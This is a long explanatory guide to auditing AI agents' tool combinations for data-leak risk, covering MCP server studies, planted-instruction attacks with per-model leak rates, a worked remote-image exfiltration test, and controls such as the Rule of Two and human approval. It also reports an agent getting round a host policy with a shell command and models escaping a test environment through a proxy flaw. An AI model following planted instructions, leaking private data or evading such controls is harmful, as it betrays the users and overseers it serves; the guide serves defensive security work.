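O was most common among email and messaging servers (37% had it), P among development tools (29%) and U among social media servers (28%). One of the two tools that combine O, P and U is `execute-command`, which runs shell commands. The paper's detailed server counts add up to 368 instead of 370, which makes no practical difference.

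Four in five flagged tools dropped out at the third stage. Some presumably can't do what their descriptions suggest, but many were not properly tested. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers couldn't get, for example because signing up required a credit card or a company account. Others needed a database or a desktop program that was impractical to set up at this scale.

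The confirmed counts are therefore best read as minimums. The collection included 152 information-retrieval servers, which are designed to bring in outside text, but the researchers confirmed U in only 36 of them. A company auditing its own agent already has the tokens, so it can test tools that the researchers had to skip.

At least one server also looks mislabelled. The paper lists the Hacker News server as having nine outbound tools and no source of untrusted input, even though Hacker News is a public forum.

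The reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the labels the model assigned (its precision), and the model assigned 98.0% of the labels the reviewers thought correct (its recall). It therefore added many more false labels than it missed correct ones, and false labels are the safer kind of error for an audit.

The recall figure is probably too high, though. The reviewers worked from the model's summary and reasoning, with the original description for reference, so they could easily have missed whatever the model missed. Nobody read the code at this stage, and the trial run in the third stage tested only the abilities that the second had flagged. If a tool's description left out an upload, as Shi and colleagues found with a PDF converter, the trial run would probably not have tested for it.

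People took about 21 seconds per tool to check the labels. At that pace, one person could review 100 tools in about 35 minutes, so it is hard to justify relying on the model's labels without human review.

### The chance that ten servers cover all three legs

Only two of the 1,360 servers had all three parts of the trifecta, but a host can connect to many servers at once. The census can be used to estimate how often a random selection of servers would have all three parts between them.

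Suppose someone connects ten servers picked at random, and each server supplies at most one leg. The chances that a given pick supplies U, P or O are:

- u = 128/1,360, or 9.4%;
- p = 155/1,360, or 11.4%;
- o = 96/1,360, or 7.1%.

The chance that all ten servers lack U is (1 − u)¹⁰, or about 37%. The same calculation gives 30% for P and 48% for O. Subtracting all three from 1 would count some selections twice, because a selection can lack two legs or all three. The full formula corrects for this:

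1 − (1 − u)¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰ − (1 − o)¹⁰ + (1 − u − p)¹⁰ + (1 − u − o)¹⁰ + (1 − p − o)¹⁰ − (1 − u − p − o)¹⁰

With the numbers filled in, this is

1 − 0.372 − 0.298 − 0.481 + 0.097 + 0.165 + 0.130 − 0.038 ≈ 0.20

so about one selection in five would have the trifecta. The chance rises steeply with the number of servers:

| Servers | Chance of all three legs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 20% |
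| 20 | 59% |

The assumption of one leg per server hardly affects the result. Including the nine servers that the paper lists with two or three legs raises the ten-server figure to about 21%, and treating the legs as statistically independent raises it to 23%.

The assumption that users choose servers at random matters much more. Somebody building an office assistant will deliberately connect email, files and web search, completing the trifecta with three servers, while somebody who connects ten database servers may never complete it. The calculation also leaves out the host's built-in tools and every tool the researchers couldn't confirm, and both omissions make the result too low.

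Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security, has published much higher figures. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* rates 9% of single servers as high-risk, 52% of combinations of three and 92% of combinations of ten. Its test requires a sensitive capability and untrusted input, but not an outbound channel. Pynt found a sensitive capability in 72% of the servers, so almost any combination that takes in untrusted input will fail. If about 22% of servers took in untrusted input, random combinations of three and ten would fail at roughly the published rates. The figures are believable for this looser test, but they don't measure how often the lethal trifecta occurs.

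### Attacks on assembled chains

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an agent with all three capabilities would leak data. They built ten chains from fairly popular tools, each with one tool for untrusted input (U), one for private data (P) and one for outbound communication (O). Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used only a Microsoft 365 server.

For each chain, the researchers planted instructions in content that the first tool would read. They then gave Cursor a routine request, such as fetching a page. Cursor used its default model and ran tools without asking for approval. The researchers repeated each attack ten times.

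| Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound channel | Leaks in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Local file | Gmail message | 8 |
| Web page | Configuration of a desktop tool | Notion page | 7 |
| Web page | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 |
| Web page | Slack history | Email campaign | 4 |
| Gmail message | Record of recent tool calls | New issue | 3 |
| Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 email | 3 |
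| Web page | Environment variables | Slack message | 2 |
| Web page | Linear projects | Monday.com item | 2 |
| Web page | Database query | Linear issue | 1 |
| Web page | Monday.com board | Discogs folder name | 0 |

Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. Some of the outbound tools write to shared workspaces such as Notion and Linear. In a real audit, these tools would supply O only if an attacker could open the page or issue they write to.

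In the one chain that never worked, the agent had to read a work plan and publish it as the name of a folder in a record collection. Zhao and colleagues think it failed because the tools were too unrelated for the model to naturally use together. That is plausible, but ten failures are weak evidence of safety. An attack that works 26% of the time would still fail every attempt in about 5% of ten-attempt tests (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

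The researchers then took the most successful chain and tried it with more models in five different hosts. They wrote the planted instructions in three styles and ran each combination five times. Adding up their results for each model gives these totals:

| Model | Leaks | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
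| Cursor's default | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |

Even the newest models named, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year behind the current ones, so the table can't show how often such an attack would work today. It does show that the success rate depends heavily on the model, so an auditor can't assume that one agent's rate applies to another.

The zero success rates also come from three fixed texts, which the researchers didn't adapt after a failure. An attacker who adapted their text after a failure, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did in their tests, might sometimes succeed.

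In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 leaked in 9 of 15 trials in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but in only 3 of 60 in the other four hosts. This is an exception to their conclusion that a model behaves similarly in every host. Testing a model in one host and deploying it in another may therefore give a misleading result.

Every trial ran with automatic approval, which removes the user's chance to refuse a call. The paper cites usage figures in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users approve everything automatically.

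### Chains inside one server

SCAN-MCP, the scanner built by Zha and colleagues, works from source code instead of descriptions. They collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025, more than a year before their November 2026 paper, so many of the programs have probably changed.

The scanner goes from code to a report in five steps:

1. It finds the function behind each tool. Developers register tools in many different ways, so a language model proposes the function. The program accepts the proposal only if the function is in the project's own reachable code, the surrounding code connects it to the tool, and the reported location matches the original file.
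2. It extracts that function together with the project's other functions that it calls. It notes calls to outside libraries but doesn't follow them.
3. The model lists the tool's inputs and its sensitive operations, such as writing a file or running a command. The prompt asks it to cite the code for each one.
4. The model looks for dangerous flows within each tool and judges which tools can feed one another. The program then discards any chain that fails the conditions on its start, end, links and length.
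5. For each remaining flow or chain, the model writes a test that specifies the calls to make, the inputs to use and the effect to expect, such as a new file appearing.

About 11% of the tools dropped out at the first step because the scanner couldn't find their code.

The scanner produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) described chains and the rest described flaws in single tools. The reported flaws are not confirmed, because nobody has run most of the tests. Some reports also repeat each other. When the researchers grouped similar ones, 25,511 groups remained, 27% of them chains.

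To find out how many reports were real, the researchers sampled 100 servers, which had produced 150 reports. Analysts ran each test in an isolated virtual machine and confirmed a report only if the predicted effect occurred. They confirmed 124 of the 150 reports (83%): 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 chains. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers.

The researchers then tested whether the last tool in each of the 19 chains could produce the effect alone. For each chain, they returned the machine to the same clean state and used only that tool, trying valid, repeated and encoded inputs. They couldn't reproduce the effect in any case. This is good evidence that the earlier tools mattered, and that an auditor who examined only the last tool would have missed the danger.

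Some of the sampled chains had three or four tools, and one in the middle might have contributed nothing. To show that a chain is a minimal unsafe set, meaning that every tool in it is necessary, the researchers would have had to remove each tool in turn and check whether the rest were still unsafe.

One confirmed chain used a browser server with separate tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. The agent opens an attacker's page, clicks the button that asks for a file, and uploads a private file from the machine it runs on. Opening and clicking seem to affect only the browser, and uploading is an ordinary feature. The server's vendor first told the researchers the problem was outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, it changed how the upload tool handles file paths.

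In these tests, the analysts called the tools themselves rather than tricking a model into calling them. The results show what an attacker could do after taking control of an agent's tool calls. The trials by Zhao and colleagues also measured how often an attacker could get that control.

### How far the scanner's numbers reach

The result of 19 out of 20 comes from a small sample that differs from the whole collection. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%. Chains made up 13% of the sampled reports but 31% of all reports. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none of those in the sample. The model has far more pairs of tools to judge on these servers, and nobody knows whether its reports about them are as reliable.

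Confirmation rates can vary widely between studies. *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser's sweep of 19,000 server repositories for the security company Trend Micro, found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities identified by AI were exploitable. The number of vulnerabilities a scanner reports therefore means very little until someone has tested a sample of them.

Zha and colleagues also switched off parts of SCAN-MCP to find out what each part contributed. They used the same 100 servers each time.

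| Version | Reports | Confirmed | Confirmed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scanner | 150 | 124 (83%) | 19 of 20 |
| Without extracting each tool's code | 215 | 46 (21%) | None reported |
| Without the filters on evidence and patterns | 519 | 168 (32%) | 27 of 96 |
| Without links between tools | 130 | 105 (81%) | None reported |
| Language model alone, reading the raw code | 126 | 64 (51%) | 6 of 8 |

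The filters raised the scanner's precision from 32% to 83%, but they also removed 44 of the 168 confirmed flaws (26%) that it found without them. The removed flaws included 8 of the 27 confirmed chains.

That tradeoff makes sense for a survey of 10,000 servers, but less so for a company auditing one agent. The filters removed 369 reports across 100 servers, an average of fewer than four per server, and about one in eight of the removed reports was real. A company that can read four more reports per server should probably switch the filters off.

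The count of 168 may be incomplete, because AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that the full version of SCAN-MCP had missed. AI-Infra-Guard found no chains because it checked each tool separately.

SCAN-MCP's most important limit for a capability audit is that it examines one server at a time, so the 31% figure doesn't cover agents that combine several servers. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested such agents and found that data crossed between servers in violation of the study's policy at rates from 11.5% to 41.3%, depending on the model. The kind of mechanism that carried the data predicted these violations better than the choice of model did, which supports auditing the connections between tools even when the model is good.

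### Bugs that add a leg

The tools in the census by Zhao and colleagues were mostly performing their ordinary functions. Two other studies looked for bugs in servers. Such bugs can give a tool capabilities that its developer never intended.

In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) used their scanner, MCP-BiFlow, to trace data through the code of 15,452 server repositories. The scanner follows data from a tool's arguments to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and from outside content or sensitive data to the result that the tool returns. In a test on 32 known vulnerabilities, it found 30, while the best of four other scanners found 11.

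MCP-BiFlow found 549 groups of possible flaws in the full collection. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, and 111 of those paths let an attacker run code. The reviewers applied a strict standard because they meant to report the flaws to developers, so the rejected groups aren't all false alarms. They rejected 122 groups because the caller didn't control where a request went.

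One of the vulnerable servers is a text editor whose only tool views and changes files, so an auditor reading the description would label it P and S (state change). But if someone asks to view a folder, the code inserts the folder's path into a shell command. It checks only that the path is absolute, and an absolute path can still contain a command. The tool can therefore run anything its account can run, and on a machine with an internet connection, all four labels apply.

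The 87 servers make up less than 1% of the collection, whereas Zhao and colleagues confirmed at least one leg in 27% of the servers they studied. The comparison is rough because the two studies chose and tested servers differently, but it suggests that a scanner that looks only for bugs would miss most of what a capability audit is meant to find.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, identified 640 servers running on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them, which led to 68 vulnerability reports. The attacker in this study calls a server directly. Padilla left out local servers and attacks that inject text into an agent.

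Of the tested servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard way of granting a program access to an account. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them required an API key or a fixed token. Only one scan counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, and it found 106 of 464 (23%). Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared, mostly from their names and descriptions, to offer a shell without access controls.

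An auditor may need to label a tool differently if anyone can write to the server it reads from. For example, notes that an agent saves on such a server look like the company's own text, but a stranger could have added an instruction to them. The tool that reads the notes therefore supplies untrusted content (U).

A web fetch tool can supply P as well as U and O if it returns passwords from an internal address. Padilla asked one server's tool to open an internal address from which programs running on Amazon's cloud can get passwords. The tool took 11.9 seconds to respond, against 0.3 seconds in a comparison test. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the address, but deliberately retrieved no data, and a slow response alone doesn't show what the tool would have returned. An auditor with permission to test the server can find out by reading the response.

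The set of servers Padilla scanned changed very quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared by the fourth, three days later. One person did all the manual checking and hasn't yet measured how often the automated tests raise false alarms, so the counts for each type of flaw are estimates.

### Testing the support assistant's finding

The auditor of the shop's support assistant has identified a dangerous combination without running it, and has tested the image channel separately. The public studies suggest running the whole chain, running its last tool alone, and then letting the model attempt the chain itself.

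For the first, the auditor adds an invented customer to the database and opens a dummy ticket. The auditor then calls `read_ticket`, looks up the customer with `query_customers`, and uses `post_internal_note` to post a note containing a remote image whose address ends with the phone number from the lookup. When a staff member opens the ticket, the auditor's web server logs a request containing that number.

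The auditor starts again with a new ticket and calls only `post_internal_note`, using nothing from the database. The staff screen still requests the image, but the address contains no customer data. The leak therefore requires both the customer lookup and the note.

Finally, the auditor writes the attack into a ticket and has the assistant handle it ten times. The model doesn't follow the planted instructions in any of the runs and writes an ordinary note each time. The auditor records this result beside the finding but leaves the finding open, because ten failures can't rule out a success rate of 26% and a real attacker could keep rewriting the ticket.

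## Removing a leg after a dangerous combination is found

The capabilities listed in a finding are dangerous only in combination, so removing any one of them fixes the problem. The auditor looks for the one the agent can most easily do without, and for a way to enforce its removal outside the model. Telling the agent in its prompt not to send data out doesn't remove its ability to do so.

### Meta's three configurations

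The Rule of Two permits an agent to have any two of three properties: untrusted input (A), sensitive access (B), and state change or outside communication (C). Meta gives an invented example of each pair.

A travel assistant keeps A and B because it searches the web (A) and holds the user's personal details for bookings (B). Meta restricts C by having the user confirm every action, such as paying a deposit. It also lets the assistant open only web addresses that a trusted source returned, so the model can't make up an address that contains a phone number. An attacker who owned many of the returned pages could still learn a little from which ones the assistant opened.

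A research assistant keeps A (untrusted input) and C (outbound communication) because it fills in forms on any website and reads whatever comes back. Meta removes B (access to private data) by running the browser in a sandbox without the user's logins and giving the agent little private information beyond the user's request. The assistant then can't do tasks that need the user's accounts, such as comparing a new insurance quote with last year's bill.

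A coding agent keeps B and C so it can change production systems quickly with little human involvement. Meta removes A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. People can review material that the filter blocked by mistake and let the agent read it.

GitHub's lockdown mode removes a leg in public repositories by withholding outsiders' text from the agent. This also stops the agent from sorting bug reports from the public. The filter is based on who posted the text, so an outsider's message still reaches the agent if a colleague pastes it in.

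### Fresh sessions and one-way switches

Some agents need all three properties but not at the same time. The Rule of Two applies to a session, so a developer can split the work into sessions that each start with an empty context.

Suppose the shop wanted its support assistant to email customers directly. One session could read the ticket and return only an order number and one of five complaint types. An ordinary program would check that the order belonged to the customer who wrote the ticket. A new session, which never sees the ticket, would then look up the order and send the email. If the first session passed on a written summary instead, the summary could contain the attacker's instructions. The drawback is that some requests don't fit any of the five types, such as one from a customer who needs the parcel by Friday for a funeral.

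GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows, a product that runs an agent behind a firewall without access to passwords or keys. The agent can read the repository but only queue its changes. After it exits, ordinary programs check the queue. They reject any kind of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and can remove secrets and web addresses. GitHub acknowledges that this design trades usefulness for security, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other files from the host machine. It therefore lets the agent read the host's files but covers selected folders with empty ones.

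A session can also change configuration partway through. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet with A and C, then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems (B). The order matters because everything the agent has read stays in its context:

- If the agent browses, loses communication and then opens the private systems, it may have read an attacker's instructions, but it can't send out what it finds.
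- If it opens the private systems first and then browses, the data is already in the context when the instructions arrive. Closing the private systems before browsing doesn't help.
- If it follows the safe order but later regains communication, it has both the instructions and the data, and can send the data out.

The switch therefore has to be one-way for the rest of the session, and the host has to make it, since a hijacked model might not. Disabling communication isn't enough, because C also includes changing state. Unless the internal systems are read-only at that point, instructions from a web page could still lead the agent to delete records.

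The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex removes private data before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase can read any secrets the user has configured and use the network to install software. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. A malicious package could still steal the secrets while it was being installed.

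### What enforces the removal

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security teams, *Agent security in the enterprise*, distinguishes enforced controls (such as a rule that blocks unapproved destinations) from advisory checks (such as a second model that recommends escalation). It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. It also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment system should enforce its own spending threshold.

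The main options differ in what they cost the user and how they fail:

| Enforced by | Example | What the user loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network rule | The agent's machine can contact only listed sites | Most live web pages | A listed site passes the data on, or another machine makes the request |
| Credential scope | The database login opens only one customer's record | Answers that draw on several customers' records | The credential permits more than its description suggests |
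| Host policy | The host doesn't load the email tool | Automatic emails | Another tool, such as a shell, can do the same thing |
| Human approval | A person confirms each email | Time and attention | The person confirms without checking |

Antigravity's agent got round a host policy by printing a blocked file with a shell command. Network rules can also have bugs. Alhindi notes that the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July did so through a flaw in the package proxy, their only permitted outbound channel.

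To make such limits harder to bypass, Alhindi ran each agent and tool as an isolated program on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked security proofs. Each agent could call only the tools its job required. On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. The kernel blocked 73% of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. It couldn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it was allowed to call, so an agent that approves invoices could still approve a false one.

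A vendor can also offer a restriction as an optional setting. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes one for ChatGPT that limits outbound requests. The user gets cached web pages instead of live ones, may not see images in answers, and can't use deep research or agent mode. The setting doesn't keep planted instructions out of what the model reads, so they can still make an answer wrong.

GitHub's MCP server has a comparable setting, a read-only mode, but only about 17% of users had enabled it by March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. Many of the others presumably need their agents to have write access. An auditor should therefore check that a restriction is switched on before relying on it.

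Removing unneeded tools can also free up space in the model's context. GitHub found that loading three to ten of its most-used tools, instead of the default sets, reduced the space tools took up by about 60–90%. Other restrictions make work harder, and OpenAI's guide warns that this can push people towards tools their company controls less.

### Human approval as a substitute

Meta accepts human approval in place of removing a leg but warns that users may confirm blindly, and several measurements from 2026 suggest that they often do.

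Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

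An automatic classifier that reviews commands in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using the study to justify making that classifier the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so people protecting their own systems may do better, but that doesn't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

The classifier does not replace removing a leg either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that that month's version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

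People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

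Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to review every action. None of the overreach was an attack, and some of it was fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed.

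Even an attentive reviewer can approve a dangerous action if the approval prompt shows only the last step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

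The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
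| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving reviewers more information clearly helped, although they took longer and refused a few more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two versions is uncertain because the groups were so small. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. This difference in frequency may explain much of the gap between the results, although the participants and tasks also differed. Real attacks are rare too, so Anthropic's figure is probably the best guide to what routine prompts would catch.

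User reports show the same weaknesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, it showed the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do.

A company that relies on approval should therefore save it for a few serious actions. The approval prompt should show the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination, as OpenAI's guide recommends. Users may also pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

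Approval also has to come before the harm. OpenAI's guide notes that if an agent has already read sensitive data, approving a message before it goes out doesn't undo that, and the data may still leave by another permitted path. At the shop, staff approve replies too late to stop a remote image from leaking data.

### Turning off remote images for the support assistant

The shop can't remove untrusted input (U), because reading tickets is the assistant's job. Removing private data (P) would take two changes: limiting `query_customers` to the customer who wrote the ticket, and taking the refund limit out of the wiki pages the assistant can search. Removing the outbound channel (O) takes one change, to the staff screen, because that screen belongs to both minimal unsafe sets.

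The shop therefore turns off remote images in the helpdesk. Staff can still see customers' photos of damaged parcels, because the helpdesk stores those itself. They lose only images hosted elsewhere, such as logos in email signatures. A link could also carry data out if someone clicked it, so the shop sets the helpdesk to show web addresses in notes as plain text.

The auditor repeats the earlier test, posting notes with an invented surname in every form of image and link the helpdesk accepts. This time nothing reaches the auditor's web server, so `post_internal_note` loses its O label and keeps S (state change). The auditor then reruns the checks:

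| Check | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Fail: 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 triples | Pass: 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 triples |
| Rule of Two | Fail | Fail |
| Destructive rule | Pass | Pass |

The assistant still fails the Rule of Two because it can write notes. It needs the notes to suggest answers, so the shop keeps them and relies on staff to read each suggestion before replying, which is a form of human approval.

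That approval could fail if an attacker's ticket gets the assistant to include another customer's address in its suggested answer and a hurried member of staff sends it. The auditor records this as a separate finding and recommends limiting `query_customers` to the customer who wrote the ticket. The shop's developers schedule that change for their next release.

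## Repeating the audit when servers, tools or permissions change

The support assistant now passes the trifecta check, but only for as long as its inventory stays accurate. If a helpdesk update turned remote images back on, `post_internal_note` would become an outbound channel again, although nobody had touched the assistant. Any of these changes voids at least part of an audit:

| Change | Example at the shop | How the auditor can find it |
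|---|---|---|
| New server or skill | A developer connects a calendar server | Compare the host's configuration with the inventory |
| New tool or changed description | The helpdesk server adds a tool that emails customers | MCP notice, or a fingerprint of the tool list |
| Changed code behind a tool | `read_ticket` starts opening other customers' tickets | Package hash for local code, repeated tests for remote code |
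| Wider credential | The wiki account gains permission to edit pages | Compare the account's permissions with the inventory |
| New network rule | The assistant's server can contact any address | Compare the firewall rules and repeat the connection test |
| Data source opened to outsiders | The checkout page gets a free-text box for delivery instructions | Compare the list of people who can write to each source |
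| New display surface | Staff start reading notes in a phone app | Repeat the remote-image test in the new program |

MCP can notify a host when the tool list changes, but not about the other changes. The free-text box may be the easiest to miss, because the people who build the checkout page may not know the assistant exists. The shop could add a question to its approval form for website changes about whether the change lets outsiders write anything the assistant reads.

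Each new skill needs its own check, since some public collections contain many malicious ones. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and a Cisco report that one campaign had planted more than 800 in a single registry, about a fifth of its contents. The paper's own scanner uses a small model that can run locally and takes 20 to 30 seconds per skill, which is fast enough to use before every installation. But it checks only for malicious skills, and a legitimate skill can still give an agent the capability that completes a dangerous combination.

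### How often servers and tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools in early and recent versions of MCP servers. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, so more than half of the entries in an inventory of the early versions would have needed to be rechecked.

Two larger studies used the official MCP registry, a public list where developers publish their servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers with more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination had changed while every identifier stayed the same, though many had only rewritten their descriptions. That share includes 370 servers that kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry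 nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the whole registry for 89 days and found much less change. Only 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. These figures are lower partly because they cover a shorter period and include servers that have published only one version.

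Bharti also found that three-quarters of servers never changed, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. This uneven pattern makes it easy to miscalculate how often to repeat an audit from the daily rate of change. About 1.5% of records changed on a typical day. If a random set of servers changed each day, about 36% would change within 30 days, three times the real figure.

New servers change most often. In one group that Bharti followed from arrival, changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. But an auditor can't rely on past changes alone to choose which servers to recheck, because rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes, and rechecking everything at regular intervals.

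Neither registry study shows how often the tools themselves changed, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A server can add a tool that sends email without changing its registry record.

### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, a server's operator makes a tool malicious after users have approved it. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits Invariant Labs with first proposing the attack. *ETDI* (2025) describes a tool that asks only for permission to access the internet and change the desktop wallpaper. Weeks later, the provider, or an attacker who has broken into the server, changes the tool's code but not its name, so the user's software doesn't ask for approval again.

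An operator can also rewrite the tool's description or redirect its address. Shen and colleagues add two less obvious methods: updating one of the server's dependencies to a malicious version, and making a series of small changes that each look harmless.

Little evidence exists on how often rug pulls happen. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no tool descriptions with openly malicious instructions. The scan could have missed disguised instructions, and it would not have caught a remote server running different code from what its developer had published. Even so, most changes an auditor finds will probably be ordinary maintenance. These changes still matter because an honest developer can also add an outbound channel.

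### Notices from MCP servers

Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a host receives notices about a changed tool list only if it subscribes to them. According to Model Context Protocol, the host sends a `subscriptions/listen` request that includes `toolsListChanged`, and the server keeps the response open and sends notices through it. The subscription is lost if a local connection drops, so Model Context Protocol requires the host to send the request again after reconnecting.

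Each tool list also includes a `ttlMs` value, which suggests how many milliseconds the host can keep using its stored copy. A host that relies on this value without subscribing may use an outdated list until the time runs out. Older servers send their notices in a different way, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) points out that the standard sets no date for retiring them. A host may therefore have to support both methods for years.

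Some hosts don't act on notices that a server's tools have changed. In a forum thread titled *MCP*, users of the code editor Cursor report that it ignores changes to the tool list during a session. The thread also gives good reasons for a list to change, such as a server that offers only a `login` tool until the user signs in and then adds the rest. An auditor who lists that server's tools before signing in would record one harmless tool and miss the others.

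The server sends the notice that its list of tools has changed, so a malicious operator can leave it out. The code behind the tools can also change without a notice, because the notice covers only the list.

### Fingerprints and pinned versions

A fingerprint lets the host detect a changed definition without relying on the server to announce it. The host can do this in four steps:

1. Request the full tool list with the agent's own credential.
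2. Put each definition into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and its spacing treated the same way every time.
3. Compute a hash of the whole definition, including the name, description, inputs and annotations.
4. Compare the hash with the one stored at the last audit, and block the tool if they differ until someone has reviewed it.

Inconsistent spacing can cause false alarms. When Bharti checked 18,543 stored assessments against the current registry, 781 seemed to refer to outdated descriptions. In 34 cases, the text differed only because one program had removed spaces from the ends and the other hadn't. About half of the remaining 747 had been out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. The auditor should therefore fetch the definitions directly from the server and fingerprint the same text they assess.

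A fingerprint would catch a change in GitHub's MCP server. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) tested a call that creates a repository and specifies only its name. Version 1.3.0 made the repository public, while version 1.4.0 made it private and had a different tool definition. After a rollback to 1.3.0, the same call would create public repositories again, so a rollback needs a new audit just as an update does.

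The same paper also found releases that handled a call differently without changing the definition. For example, two releases of MCP's reference Git server, from November and December 2025, differ in this way, so a fingerprint of the definition would be identical for both.

Pinning solves most of this problem for a server that runs on the company's own machines. The configuration names an exact version instead of the latest one, and a lock file does the same for every dependency and records a hash for each package. If anybody changes a package's code, its hash no longer matches. Pinning also delays security fixes, so the company still has to update its servers, but it can audit each new version before switching to it.

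A company can't pin a remote server this way, because the operator decides what code the server runs. Kraishan suggests the user's software should at least remember the server's host and warn the user if the host changes. But the operator can change the code without changing the host or the descriptions the server sends.

| Change | Fingerprint of the definition | Hash of the installed files |
|---|---|---|
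| New description on a remote server | Detects it | No files to check |
| New code in a local server, same description | Misses it | Detects it |
| New code on a remote server, same description | Misses it | No files to check |
| New instructions that a skill downloads while running | No tool definition to check | Misses it |

For a remote server, the auditor can repeat the original tests with invented data, although a malicious operator might recognise them and return the old results. If the company doesn't trust the operator, it is safer to mark the server's tools U and O from the start, because the operator can write whatever the tools return and read whatever the agent sends them. A rug pull then can't add either label, and the credential limits what else it can do. This precaution would be excessive for the shop's helpdesk vendor, which already stores the customers' tickets.

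### Comparing successive scans

Snyk's Agent Scan saves its results and state in a file, so it can compare a new scan with an earlier one. In the Invariant Labs issue reference, warning W003 flags a changed tool description as a possible rug pull. It doesn't cover code that changes while the description stays the same. Another warning, W012, flags skills that download code or instructions while running.

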